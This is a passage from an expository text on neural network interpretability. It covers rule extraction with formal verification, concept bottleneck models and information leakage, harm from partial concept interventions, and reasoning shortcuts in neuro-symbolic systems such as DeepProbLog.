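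Prophecy finds patterns by recording the activations for many inputs and training a decision tree to predict the property from those activations. Every path from the top of the tree to a group of training inputs with the same outcome becomes a rule. Prophecy then tests the rules on new data. A rule's precision is the share of inputs matching the pattern for which the conclusion holds. Its recall is the share of inputs for which the conclusion holds that match the pattern.

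Gopinath and colleagues give three examples from a small network that reads handwritten digits and two from CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, which they used to tell cars from trucks:

| Conclusion | Conditions | Training inputs covered | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly read as 2 | 15 | 917 | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| Correctly read as 5 | 12 | 4,332 | 100% | 78.2% |
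| Digit misread | 7 | 54 | 80% | 30% |
| CLIP is right | 6 | 277 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| CLIP is wrong | 3 | 21 | 36.4% | 8.2% |

All five rules were correct for every training input they covered, so the test figures measure how much of that accuracy holds on new inputs. The rule for the digit 2 covers less than a fifth of the relevant images, so an auditor would need more rules to explain the rest.

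The results for CLIP are weaker than they look. Judging from the published percentages, the test set contained 100 images that CLIP classified correctly and 49 that it didn't. Always answering "CLIP is right" would therefore be correct 67.1% of the time, slightly more often than the rule. The rule for errors was right for four of the 11 test images it covered, or 36%, while 33% of all the test images were errors. Gopinath and colleagues see potential in these rules, but from these figures they seem to be mostly coincidences. That would not be surprising, because the tree could choose from 263,168 activations and had fewer than 350 training images.

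For the digit network, Prophecy passes the most widely applicable rule for each digit to a verifier called Marabou. To prove a rule for 5, Marabou searches a given region for an input that gets a higher score for another digit. If it proves that no such input exists for any other digit, the rule holds for every input in the region, which testing on examples can't establish.

Marabou proved the rule for 5 in 15 seconds. The rule concerns a layer of ten units, which appear to be the network's scores for the ten digits. If they are, the rule requires a score above 2,202 for 5 and below 1,800 for every other digit except 9, which already rules out those digits and leaves little to prove. The rule for 2 concerns an earlier layer and was harder. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out confusion with the digits 4 to 9 but had run out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

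A reader of such a proof has to check which region it covers. Prophecy begins with a box around the training images that match the pattern, which sets a minimum and maximum for every pixel and every activation in the layer. The proof doesn't cover matching images outside the box. If the proof fails, Prophecy shrinks the region, first by fixing the layer's activations and finally by fixing the input to a single image. That last step always succeeds, but it proves only what running the network on that image would show.

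The rules can also split a larger proof into steps. To show that every input with property *A* leads to output *B*, a verifier can prove that *A* leads to the pattern σ and that σ leads to *B*, which may be easier than analysing the whole network at once. This works even if nobody knows what σ means. But a person can learn very little about what the network has learned from a rule such as "if unit 31 is inactive and unit 29 is active, the digit is a 2", even if the rule is proven. Gopinath and colleagues describe work that links patterns to human concepts by using those concepts as the conclusions of the rules. Such a link can be tested on labelled images, but a verifier can't prove it without a formal definition of a concept such as "fence".

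### Does the label belong to the network?

The philosopher Tim Räz doubts that methods of this kind can reliably identify a network's concepts. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023), he grants that networks learn more than the classes people train them on. A network trained to recognise hangars may also learn something like "airplane". But a human has to interpret what the network learned as "airplane", and Räz gives two reasons why that interpretation may be wrong.

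The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument is that the best explanation in a limited set can still be false, because the true one may not be in the set. "Bullring" was chosen because the collection had no label for sports fields in general. A hierarchy of two million classes makes the set larger, but concept induction still starts from the objects that annotators listed. It can generalise from "car" to "motor vehicle", but it can't find vertical rails or shiny surfaces if nobody recorded them.

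Some methods use a second network to enlarge the set of concepts. CLIP-Dissect, for instance, uses CLIP to compare a unit's most activating images with 20,000 common English words (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023, *From Neural Activations to Concepts*). But Bykov and colleagues point out that people then have to trust a second network whose workings are also unexplained.

Räz's other reason comes from W. V. O. Quine, who argued that pointing at examples never settles what a word refers to. Where people see a plane, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Both descriptions fit the same parts of the photographs, so more photographs of ordinary planes won't decide between them. The "broccoli, cheese" unit may be a real example of this problem. It belongs to a network that distinguishes ten kinds of scene, and a broader concept such as "food" or "things in kitchens" could explain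 its activations equally well.

Causal checks do more than collect examples. Lee and colleagues distinguish checks that change the input and measure the unit's activation from checks that change the activation and measure the output.

If switching the "airplane" unit off lowers the score for "hangar", the network uses the unit to recognise hangars. But the score would also fall if the unit detected shiny tubes, so this check can't show whether "airplane" or "shiny tube" is the better label. The evidence is somewhat better for networks that generate images, because people can see what disappears. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which removing units labelled "tree" produced scenes with fewer trees. But removing units for leafy textures could have the same effect, and ruling that out would require checking whether hedges disappear too.

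Changing the input can separate the labels, provided that the researcher chooses cases about which they disagree:

| Photograph | Prediction for "airplane" | Prediction for "shiny tube with bars" |
|---|---|---|
| Modern airliner | active | active |
| Wooden biplane | active | inactive |
| Steel pipe with painted stripes | inactive | active |

If the unit is active for the biplane and inactive for the pipe, the description "shiny tube" is wrong. Mu and Andreas ran a similar test. They used their formulas to choose words or image patches to insert into an input, and report that the insertions changed the networks' answers in predictable ways. This weakens the complaint in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) that they did not validate their explanations, but the test covers only the units they targeted.

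Quine's problem remains in principle, because some third description, such as "thing with wings", will fit all the results so far. This matters less for an audit than it seems, because an auditor can use any image on which two descriptions disagree to test them. If they agree on every image the network could receive, even the wrong description will predict the unit's behavior correctly.

The bad-lot problem is harder to solve. Researchers would photograph a striped pipe only if they already suspected that the unit might respond to one, and a network may rely on patterns that no person would think of. Räz suggests combining methods that work in different ways, for instance by also generating an artificial image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. Someone who wasn't looking for stripes might notice them in such an image. But a person still has to recognise what is in it, so two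 methods can agree on a label because the same person, with the same vocabulary, interpreted both. Räz also suggests testing the methods on artificial images in which researchers have labelled the parts and textures as well as the objects. Researchers could then measure how often a method gives the right label when it is available, and how confidently the method gives a wrong one when the right label is removed from the list.

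## Models built to predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts from its input and then computes its answer from those predictions. Its designers choose the concepts before training and reserve a number for each one, so nobody has to search the trained model for a "fence" unit or guess which words fit a hidden unit. Training can still fail to make the number reserved for "fence" represent fences.

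### How a concept bottleneck works

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. It has two parts:

$$c = g(x), \qquad y = f(c)$$

Here *x* is the input, such as a photograph, and *g* is a neural network that gives each concept a score between 0 and 1. The function *f* turns those scores into the answer *y*.

Suppose a model distinguishes gulls from pigeons by two concepts, "webbed feet" and "hooked beak". Its *f* calculates 4 × webbed feet + 2 × hooked beak − 3 and predicts "gull" if the result is positive. For a photograph of a gull standing in shallow water, *g* outputs 0.2 for webbed feet and 0.6 for hooked beak. The result is −1, which the logistic function converts to a 27% probability of a gull, so the model predicts "pigeon". A person who can make out the feet then changes 0.2 to 1, which researchers call an intervention. This raises the result to 2.2 and the probability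 to 90%, so the prediction changes to "gull".

Training needs photographs with labels for both the species and the concepts. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, write out the usual loss, which comes to

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{concept}}$$

where the first term measures errors in the answer, the second averages the errors over the concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count. With the standard logarithmic loss, the gull photograph gives a task loss of −ln 0.27 = 1.31. The concept losses are −ln 0.2 = 1.61 and −ln 0.6 = 0.51, which average 1.06. With λ = 1 the total is 2.37. With λ = 0.01 it is 1.32, and training would hardly correct the mistake about the feet.

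In joint training, *g* and *f* are trained together on this sum. In sequential training, *g* is trained first, and *f* is then trained on *g*'s predictions. In independent training, *f* is trained on the true concept labels and receives *g*'s predictions only after training.

If *f* is a short formula, it meets the three conditions for an explicit structure, but the layers inside *g* are as hard to read as those of any other network.

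### Correcting and editing such a model

Few real datasets have concept labels, and these are often noisy, so it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the model or the labels. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates artificial data with a known rule. In one task, models classify pictures of robots as "Glorps" or "Drents" by the shape or presence of body parts such as feet, hands and knees.

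A concept bottleneck model built on the seven concepts that the rule uses was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 88% for an ordinary network. When the researchers corrected its concept predictions, its accuracy rose to 92%. In this setting, a person who can see the robots but doesn't know the rule can therefore get better answers by correcting the bottleneck model's concepts than by relying on the ordinary network.

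The benefit of corrections depends on which concepts people get right. Skirzyński and colleagues compared corrections from a simulated expert with those from a language model. Both sources were right about 80% of the time, but the expert's answers achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 11% for the language model's. The language model's answers about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, were guesses. When only the answers about knees were swapped between the two sources, their results switched too.

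Editing *f* by hand can also go wrong. In the true rule, knees count against one of the two answers, but the researchers imposed a plausible-looking constraint that set their weight to zero. This made the model more accurate before any corrections, because *g* could not detect knees anyway, but it reduced the benefit of correcting the model from about 8 percentage points to 1 or 2. Checking only the accuracy before corrections would have missed this loss.

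Bottleneck models did best on a task that splits exactly into concepts. A finished Sudoku is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit once, so 27 yes-or-no concepts determine whether a board is valid. Models had to reach 99% accuracy on the boards they judged and could pass the rest to a person. From clear images, a standard bottleneck model judged about 80% of the boards without help, and an ordinary network judged 2.6%. But errors add up when every concept has to be right. If each of 27 independent predictions is wrong 1% of the time, 24% of boards will have at least one wrong prediction, and at 3% that rises to 56%.

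### Choosing among stored rules

A weighted sum is easy to read but can't express every useful rule. A neural network can, but then nobody can read *f* either. The Concept-based Memory Reasoner, which Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2024) presented in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, stores a small "rulebook" of logical rules and learns which to use. For each input it works as follows:

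1. One network predicts the concepts.
2. Another network, the rule selector, examines the same input and gives each stored rule a probability.
3. The model evaluates the rules on the predicted concepts and averages the results by those probabilities.

In every rule, each concept is either required, forbidden or irrelevant. A rulebook for "seabird" might contain:

| Rule | Webbed feet | Hooked beak | Forked tail |
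|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | required | required | irrelevant |
| 2 | required | forbidden | required |

Say the model gives a photograph of a tern 0.9 for webbed feet, 0.2 for a hooked beak and 0.8 for a forked tail. Rule 1 gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and rule 2 gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.58. If the selector puts 10% on rule 1 and 90% on rule 2, the probability of "seabird" is 0.54.

The rules are learned but stay fixed after training, so a program can prove properties of them before anyone uses the model. Both rules above require webbed feet, so whatever the selector does, the model will never classify something as a seabird if it has predicted that the feet are not webbed. Debot and colleagues used this method to prove that a model trained on photographs of celebrities never assigns wavy hair to a face it has classified as bald. The proof covers only the predicted concept "bald", so the model can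 still assign wavy hair to a bald man if it fails to classify him as bald.

People can also add rules during training. In a task that involved adding two handwritten digits, Debot and colleagues deliberately made the rulebook too small. One learned rule for the sum 8 loosely covered both 3 + 5 and 4 + 4. After they added the rule for 3 + 5 by hand, the learned rule narrowed to 4 + 4.

The weak point is the selector, which can make the decision by itself. Debot and colleagues prove that three rules are enough for the model to match any neural network on a yes-or-no question, whatever the concepts are: "always yes", "yes if every concept is present" and "yes if every concept is absent". The selector picks the first rule to answer yes, or one of the others that is false for the input to answer no. They concede that the selector then becomes "a proxy" for the answer. To discourage this, training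 rewards rules that resemble the concepts in the examples they apply to.

The reward helps, but information from the images still reaches the answer through the selector. When the researchers removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1, the remaining concepts no longer distinguished the two. A decision tree using the same concepts got 77.6% of the sums right, while the Memory Reasoner got 94.7%. The difference must come from the selector, which receives the images. A reader of the rulebook therefore knows every rule the model might apply but not why it chose a particular one.

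A successor, the Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner, extends the idea to *g*. A neural network still predicts the most basic concepts, but the model derives the others by selecting from stored rules. It could derive "seabird" from "webbed feet" and "hooked beak", then use "seabird" in a rule for "gull". People can therefore read more of the path from photograph to answer, although a network still selects each rule.

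### Leakage

Even a model without a selector can pass hidden information through its concepts. Suppose two species of gull share every concept label, including "white belly". A model that used only the labels could not distinguish them. But *g* outputs a score for each concept. If it gives "white belly" a score of 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for the other, *f* can separate them perfectly with a cutoff of 0.94.

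Training encourages this because the two scores are both close to the correct value of 1, so their concept losses are only 0.09 and 0.03, while the difference between them greatly reduces the task loss. A person who inspects the model sees "white belly: yes" for both species and can't tell why the answers differ. If the person confirms the concept by setting it to exactly 1, every bird's score is above the cutoff, and the model misclassifies the species that scored 0.91, which it had previously identified correctly.

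Researchers call this leakage: a predicted concept contains more information than its name accounts for. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms with mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *C*ᵢ be the true label of concept *i*, *Ĉ*ᵢ the model's version of it, and *Y* the correct answer:

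$$\text{task leakage:}\quad I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

$$\text{inter-concept leakage:}\quad I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

In the gull example, if the species are equally common, the label "white belly" carries no information about a bird's species, but the score carries one bit, which is task leakage. Inter-concept leakage would occur if the "white belly" score also carried more information than the true labels do about whether the bird had webbed feet.

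Skirzyński and colleagues measured both in four kinds of model trained on the robots: the standard model; CEM, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score; ProbCBM, which represents each concept by a probability distribution; and ECBM, which trains concept detection and the final answer together. Their inter-concept measure compares two predicted concepts with each other, rather than a predicted concept with a true one.

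| Leakage | Standard | CEM | ProbCBM | ECBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-task | 0.0523 | 0.0982 | 0.1084 | 0.0017 |
| Inter-concept | 0.0124 | 0.0240 | 0.0414 | 0.0000 |

These values come from a single training run, so the order of CEM and ProbCBM may not mean much. ECBM has a very low leakage score because it predicts the label directly from the image until somebody intervenes. Its answer doesn't depend on its concepts, so they contain hardly any extra information about the label. A low leakage score is therefore a good sign only if the model also uses its concepts.

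### Tests that expose leakage

Skirzyński and colleagues checked what a model's answers depend on by intervening with the model's own concept predictions, rounded to "present" or "absent". If *g* had given a concept 0.91, they set it to "present". A person would read the concept the same way before and after, so any loss of accuracy must come from information that the rounding removed or from the way the model handles interventions.

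The researchers also ran the test on models whose concepts came from automated sources, which are popular because human labels are expensive. A standard bottleneck trained on concepts written by a language model lost 7.8 percentage points on the robots concerned, whether it used its own concept predictions or the true labels. With concepts that people would plausibly have listed, the same design lost nothing when it used its own predictions and gained 27.7 points when it used the true labels.

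The pattern also appeared in real photographs:

| Data and source of concept labels | Accuracy before | After correcting all concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions, automated | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| Birds, human annotators | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| Birds, automated | 84.8% | 44.5% |

The bird figures come from one training run on 25 species, but a model that identified birds by the listed features would be unlikely to lose 40 points of accuracy when its predicted features were replaced with the true ones. Before the replacement, that model was by far the more accurate of the two, so anyone comparing them on accuracy alone would have chosen it.

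In another test, Huang and colleagues took a photograph of a green violetear, a hummingbird, and masked the parts that some of the model's concepts describe. The scores of several affected concepts *rose*, and two of the four concepts shown were then wrong, but the model still named the species correctly. Something other than those parts must have supported both the concept scores and the answer. Huang and colleagues also propose a measure of how well organised the units behind the concepts are, which is high only if each group of similar units supports a single concept and each concept's units sit mostly in one group. On bird photographs, CEM predicted concepts slightly more accurately than the standard model (91.5% against 90.8%) but scored lower on this measure (0.36 against 0.50), because the units behind each concept were more scattered. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score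 doesn't show that the units respond to the right part of the picture.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) studied models in which both *g* and *f* are plain weighted sums. They replaced the concepts for a 100-class image task with random strings such as "yeoxs", and then with words from an article on Roman law. The models still classified more than 85% of the images correctly.

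Suppose an image encoder outputs two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the species depends on *a*. Let the "concepts" be *a* + *b*, named "jurisprudentes", and *a* − *b*, named "fifth". Half their sum is *a*. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so with enough concepts *f* can undo whatever *g* did, and the names don't affect the prediction. Tapli and colleagues used 2,500 random strings, more than the 2,048 numbers that their image encoder, ResNet-50, outputs.

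Their remedy is a step in *g* that replaces negative values with zero, which *f* can't simply undo. Accuracy with irrelevant concepts then fell by about 25 points. With relevant concepts, the model did better, reaching 82.3%, but a classifier without a bottleneck reached 91.3%. Training the model to imitate that classifier raised its accuracy to 85.5%, though Tapli and colleagues caution that this may have brought leakage back in. Their experiment suggests that any concept bottleneck can be checked with little effort by retraining it on nonsense concepts and measuring how much worse it gets.

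### Is leakage always bad?

Most researchers, including Antonio Almudévar and colleagues in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), treat leakage as a defect to remove. On the strict view, a concept's representation should contain nothing beyond the concept. Otherwise, correcting a concept may also change hidden information, and a person who reads the concepts can't reconstruct how the model reached its answer. Some researchers add that leaked information can include spurious patterns that fail when conditions change.

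Espinosa Zarlenga thinks this standard would make most such models useless. A concept list is seldom complete. If it omits "scales", a model that keeps strictly to the list will be bad at recognising reptiles. He argues that it is better to let the model use the missing information in a controlled way than to accept a large loss of accuracy.

His main example uses 200 species of birds and only 22 concepts. A strict model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid model, which passes 500 extra unnamed numbers to *f* alongside the concepts, identified 73.3%. Its concept predictions were almost as good, and correcting them still improved its answers. Getting that improvement required an additional training term, the task loss computed with every concept set to its true value. Without this term, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

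He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the extra numbers contain everything the photograph reveals about the species beyond the listed concepts. Localisation means that the information each listed concept offers about the species is in the part of the model that an intervention changes.

He compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species to show that the hybrid model uses its concepts much as the strict one does. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as for two strict models trained from different starting points (4.5). This is suggestive, but the smaller weights could together have more influence than the five largest. For example, 500 weights of 0.1 add up to 50, while five weights of 2 add up to 10.

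He also argues that when the list is incomplete, a strict model's predictions can't be fully explained either. That seems wrong for a model that uses only yes-or-no concepts. If its answer depends on 22 such values, a person who has those values and *f* can work out every answer it gives, including the wrong ones. The strict model often gets the species wrong, and its 47.6% accuracy is too low for deployment. But because its mistakes are predictable, it may still be the better model to study for an auditor who wants to know what a system will do.

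Skirzyński and colleagues' robot test casts doubt on the claim that a side channel makes up for a missing concept. Their human-style concept list covered only six of the ten foot shapes in the test. Three of the models can pass extra information from the image to *f*, so they could in principle have recovered the missing shapes, but none of them beat the ordinary network even when every listed concept was corrected. CEM's numbers did contain the missing information, since a probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet predicted the general foot shape from them with 99% accuracy. A probe trained on familiar feet reached only 30% to 90%. CEM's *f* had also been trained on familiar feet, and it made little use of the information about unfamiliar ones. Leaked information may therefore help on photographs like those in training but not on new kinds.

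### Harm from correcting only some concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga tested his models mainly by setting more and more concepts to their true values and measuring the effect. But a person who works with a model of 312 concepts will check only a handful. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study that situation in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote the paper, which partly corrects his own criteria.

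They define harm as an increase in the model's average error. If *R*(*S*) is the average task loss after correcting the concepts in a set *S*, and *R*(∅) the loss before any correction, the harm is

$$\eta(S) = R(S) - R(\varnothing)$$

They call this endpoint harm when *S* contains every concept on the list and partial harm when it contains only some of them.

Partial harm can occur without endpoint harm, even when there is no leakage. A model might estimate a bird's weight by adding 500 grams for webbed feet and subtracting 500 for a slender build. If a bird has both features and *g* misses both, the errors cancel and the estimate is right. Correcting only the feet makes the estimate 500 grams too high, which is partial harm. Correcting the build as well makes it right again, so there is no endpoint harm.

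Side channels can also cause a correction to make the estimate worse. Suppose *g* often misses webbed feet in water, and the model has learned to use the unnamed numbers to add 500 grams for birds that stand in water. The estimate is right until somebody corrects the value for webbed feet. The model then counts the feet twice, because it still adds the 500 grams.

Verghese and colleagues prove that sufficiency and localisation don't rule out harm from correcting the concepts. For any limit, they can construct a case in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds almost exactly, and correcting the concepts does more damage than the limit. The damage can be this large because the proof uses squared error on unbounded numbers. Both conditions concern what information the model stores, and they don't determine what *f* will do with a combination of inputs that never occurred in training.

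They then measured how common the problem is, using bird photographs, 80 lists of 50 concepts, and 512 random orders for correcting each list. Their remedy is a training term that penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse.

| Training of the hybrid model | Endpoint harm | Largest partial harm | Orders with harm at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Espinosa Zarlenga's term | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
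| With both terms | not reported here | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

Without either term, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term, correcting them all lowered the loss slightly, but in nine out of ten correction orders the model still did worse at some point than with no corrections. The new term reduced the size of the damage by more than 90%, although half of the orders still caused some. Accuracy stayed near 78% throughout. The harm was greater when the concept list left out more of what distinguishes the species. These figures are averages over many photographs, so a correction that is safe on average can still make the answer wrong for a particular bird.

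The disagreement about leakage is partly about what counts as harm. The strict side considers hidden content harmful even if every answer is right, because it misleads the reader. Espinosa Zarlenga counts lost accuracy and corrections that don't help as harm. Verghese and colleagues count any stage of correction at which the average error exceeds its starting value. A clinician who corrects two concepts and wants a better diagnosis needs the guarantee that Verghese and colleagues seek. An auditor who wants to report that a model diagnoses melanoma *because of* streaks in the skin needs something closer to the strict standard.

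### When human and machine concepts conflict

A missing concept can lower accuracy and also make the listed concepts seem to contradict each other. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North Pole and the South Pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both, which makes no sense without the concept of depth.

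The definition compares the signs of the three relationships among two listed concepts and a third direction that a sparse autoencoder has found in a network's activations. The third direction should be related to both concepts in the same way if they tend to go together, and in opposite ways if they oppose each other. When the signs don't fit this pattern, the three are called "frustrated", a term from physics.

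In one test by Parisini and colleagues, models had to tell gulls from terns. White upperparts and a gull-like shape tend to occur together. A solid wing pattern is positively associated with white upperparts but negatively associated with a gull-like shape, and this conflict makes the three concepts "frustrated". If the wing pattern's similarities to the other two are 0.6 and −0.5, the frustration score for that pair is the absolute value of their product, 0.3. The researchers calculate similarity using only the differences that affect the network's answer. Ordinary geometric similarity did not detect the conflict.

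One model was trained on white upperparts and shape, and another on those two concepts plus the wing pattern. Frustration between the first two concepts was lower in the second model. A test on 28,000 news headlines gave the same result. There, the models predicted sarcasm, with positive and negative sentiment as the listed concepts and intensity of sentiment as the missing one. Both results are only just significant (p = 0.049). In artificial data, frustration made bottleneck models less accurate and distorted the relationships between their concepts, but did not make the task harder for an ordinary network.

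This method offers another option in the dispute about leakage. Instead of using a strict bottleneck or an unnamed side channel, researchers could find the missing concept and add it to the list. So far, they have only shown that the method reacts to concepts they already had in mind. In a new field, it would point to a direction in activation space, and someone would still have to work out what that direction means.

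### A language model with a concept layer

Making a language model answer fixed questions can give it a bottleneck. Skirzyński and colleagues describe "typed decision models", in which a language model picks one of a few allowed answers to each question and a written rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether a software agent may take its next action. Little leakage is possible if the rule uses only the chosen answers, but if the rule is learned and also uses their probabilities, the difference between 0.91 and 0.97 can again affect the decision.

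Steerling-8B, a language model that the company Guide Labs released in 2026, builds concepts into the network. Just before the model predicts the next word, its state is the sum of about 33,000 concepts that it learned from labels, about 100,000 that training discovered without labels, and a residual for the rest. The score of each possible next word is a weighted sum of that state, so it divides exactly into contributions from the concepts and the residual. If the word "gull" scores 5.0, for instance, 2.1 might come from a concept for seabirds, 1.0 from one for coasts, 1.1 from a discovered concept and 0.8 from the residual.

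In that invented case, 84% of the score comes from concepts. Guide Labs reports that in its model, concepts supply on average over 84% of the contribution to each token (a word or part of a word). The company also reports that removing the residual has only a small effect on several standard benchmarks, and that the model detects its labelled concepts with an AUC of 96.2%. AUC is the pairwise score that INVERT uses for hidden units, and guessing gives 50%.

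The residual test checks whether the model relies mainly on its unnamed part, but it doesn't detect leakage through the named part. Language models of this size typically keep a few thousand numbers in their state, and a sum of 133,000 adjustable vectors can reproduce almost any such state, whatever the vectors are called. Tapli and colleagues' random strings show how well a model can perform with concepts whose names mean nothing. Training on labels could therefore, in principle, produce a model that only looks interpretable, with concept scores that track their labels fairly well but also carry other information used to predict the next word.

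Even with an AUC of 96.2%, false alarms could outnumber correct detections for concepts that are rare in ordinary text, as with the "fence" unit. With 33,000 concepts, most must be rare.

The other objection is that the concept layer comes at the end. The layers before it determine which concepts are active, and they are as opaque as the *g* of any bottleneck model. If Steerling-8B activates a concept for medical advice, a reader can see how much the concept raised the score of the next word, but not what in the conversation activated it.

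Outsiders could test much of this with methods that researchers have used on smaller models. They could round each labelled concept to "present" or "absent" and measure how much worse the predictions become, to detect information hidden in the exact scores. They could switch a concept on and ask people who don't know which one it was to identify it from the text. The most informative comparison would be with a second model trained with the labels shuffled among the concepts. If that model predicted text just as well, with 84% of the contribution still passing through its concepts, then the percentage would not be evidence that the names are right.

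## Correct rules over wrongly learned concepts

The designers of a concept bottleneck model usually label its concepts and let training find the formula that turns them into an answer. In other systems, people write the rules, label only the final answers, and leave a network to learn what each symbol in the rules stands for. The network can then attach the symbols to the wrong things even when the rules are right and every answer is correct.

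### Networks joined to logic programs

Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced DeepProbLog in 2018. It extends ProbLog, a language in which a person assigns probabilities to facts, by using a neural network to compute those probabilities from an input such as a photograph.

Consider a car that should stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light:

```
stop :- pedestrian.
stop :- red_light.
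```

Suppose that for one photograph the network outputs 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.9 for "red light". The program works through the four combinations:

| Pedestrian | Red light | Probability | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | yes |
| no | no | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | no |

The probability of "stop" is 0.18 + 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.92. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field, give a general formula, which for rules like these comes to

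$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c\,:\,\beta(c) = y} p(c \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the photograph, *c* is a combination of concept values, and β(*c*) is the answer that the rules give for that combination.

If the correct answer is "stop", the loss is −ln 0.92 = 0.08, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of "stop" from 0.92 toward 1. But the label "stop" doesn't specify whether the photograph showed a pedestrian or a red light. If the network had output 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.2 for "red light", the probability of "stop" would still be 0.92 and the loss would be the same.

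Several other systems combine networks and rules. NeurASP (2020) treats a network's outputs as probabilities of facts in an answer set program. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth, as fuzzy logic does. Abductive learning considers the combinations of concepts that would give the correct answer, picks the one closest to the network's guess, and trains the network on it as if a person had labelled it.

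### Twenty-six wrong ways to stop correctly

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a model obeys the given rules and answers correctly even though its symbols stand for the wrong things. Unlike leakage, which adds hidden information to a concept, a shortcut can make the concept itself wrong.

The rule for the car is simple enough to count every shortcut. There are four true situations, and the network assigns a combination of concept values to each:

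| True situation | Combinations that keep the answer right | Number |
|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | 1 |
| pedestrian only | pedestrian only, red light only, both | 3 |
| red light only | pedestrian only, red light only, both | 3 |
| both | pedestrian only, red light only, both | 3 |

That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps from true situations to concept values, and the car stops correctly under all of them. One map is intended, and the other 26 are shortcuts. Under one shortcut, the network swaps pedestrians and red lights. Under another, it outputs "red light" for every situation in which the car should stop.

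If *M* combinations lead to the same answer, they can be assigned to each other in *M*^*M* ways, so the number of maps grows quickly. Marconato and colleagues also describe a version of the task in which the car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. One of the eight combinations then gives "go" and seven give "stop", so 7^7 = 823,543 maps get every answer right.

Shortcuts do harm when somebody reads the model's explanation or reuses its concepts, but not if people care only about its answers in situations like those in training. A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights will stop for a pedestrian, but its explanation will be that the light is red. Marconato and colleagues also imagine moving the trained network into an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the way. If somebody steps onto the road, the network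 outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on.

### Reading digits from their sums

Adding handwritten digits is the standard test for these systems. The network sees two images and learns only from their sum. Let A, B and C be images of three different digits, and suppose the network reads each image separately and always reads the same digit the same way. The training data contain two facts:

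$$A + B = 5, \qquad A + C = 6$$

A can be anything from 0 to 5, and each choice fixes the other two:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| **2** | **3** | **4** |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

If the images show 2, 3 and 4, the other five assignments are shortcuts. Adding the fact A + A = 4 would rule them out, because A must then be 2, which determines B and C. No number of extra photographs of the same pairs would do this.

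Sums of two equal digits are especially useful because each one identifies a digit without reference to any other. Wang and colleagues based a guarantee on this in 2023, which the overview restates. Suppose a network reads *k* inputs separately, and the rules give a different answer for each value that all the inputs can share. Then, as the rate of wrong answers approaches zero, the rate of concept errors is at most on the order of the *k*-th root of that rate of wrong answers. Addition meets the condition on the rules because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on have different sums. A rule that checks whether two binary digits differ does not, because 0 and 0 give the same answer as 1 and 1. A network that read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 would still get every answer right.

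### Four causes

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rules, the training data, the loss and the family of maps that the network can learn. Changing these one at a time for the car shows what each contributes:

| What changes | New condition | Maps that fit |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | | 27 |
| the rules | the answer is different in each of the four situations | 1 |
| the training data | no photograph shows a pedestrian at a red light | 36 |
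| the loss | the network must also rebuild the situation from its concepts | 6 |
| the learnable maps | each symbol can respond only to its own object | 1 |

The number rises to 36 when a situation is missing, because the network may then assign it any of the four combinations. If the network must rebuild the situation, it can't give two situations the same concept values. This leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 maps, including one that still swaps pedestrians and red lights.

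The setup in the last row is easy to arrange for digits because a network can receive one image at a time. It is much harder to arrange for a street scene, where the pedestrian and the traffic light are in the same photograph, because separating them in advance would require a system that already recognises pedestrians.

### When correct answers guarantee correct concepts

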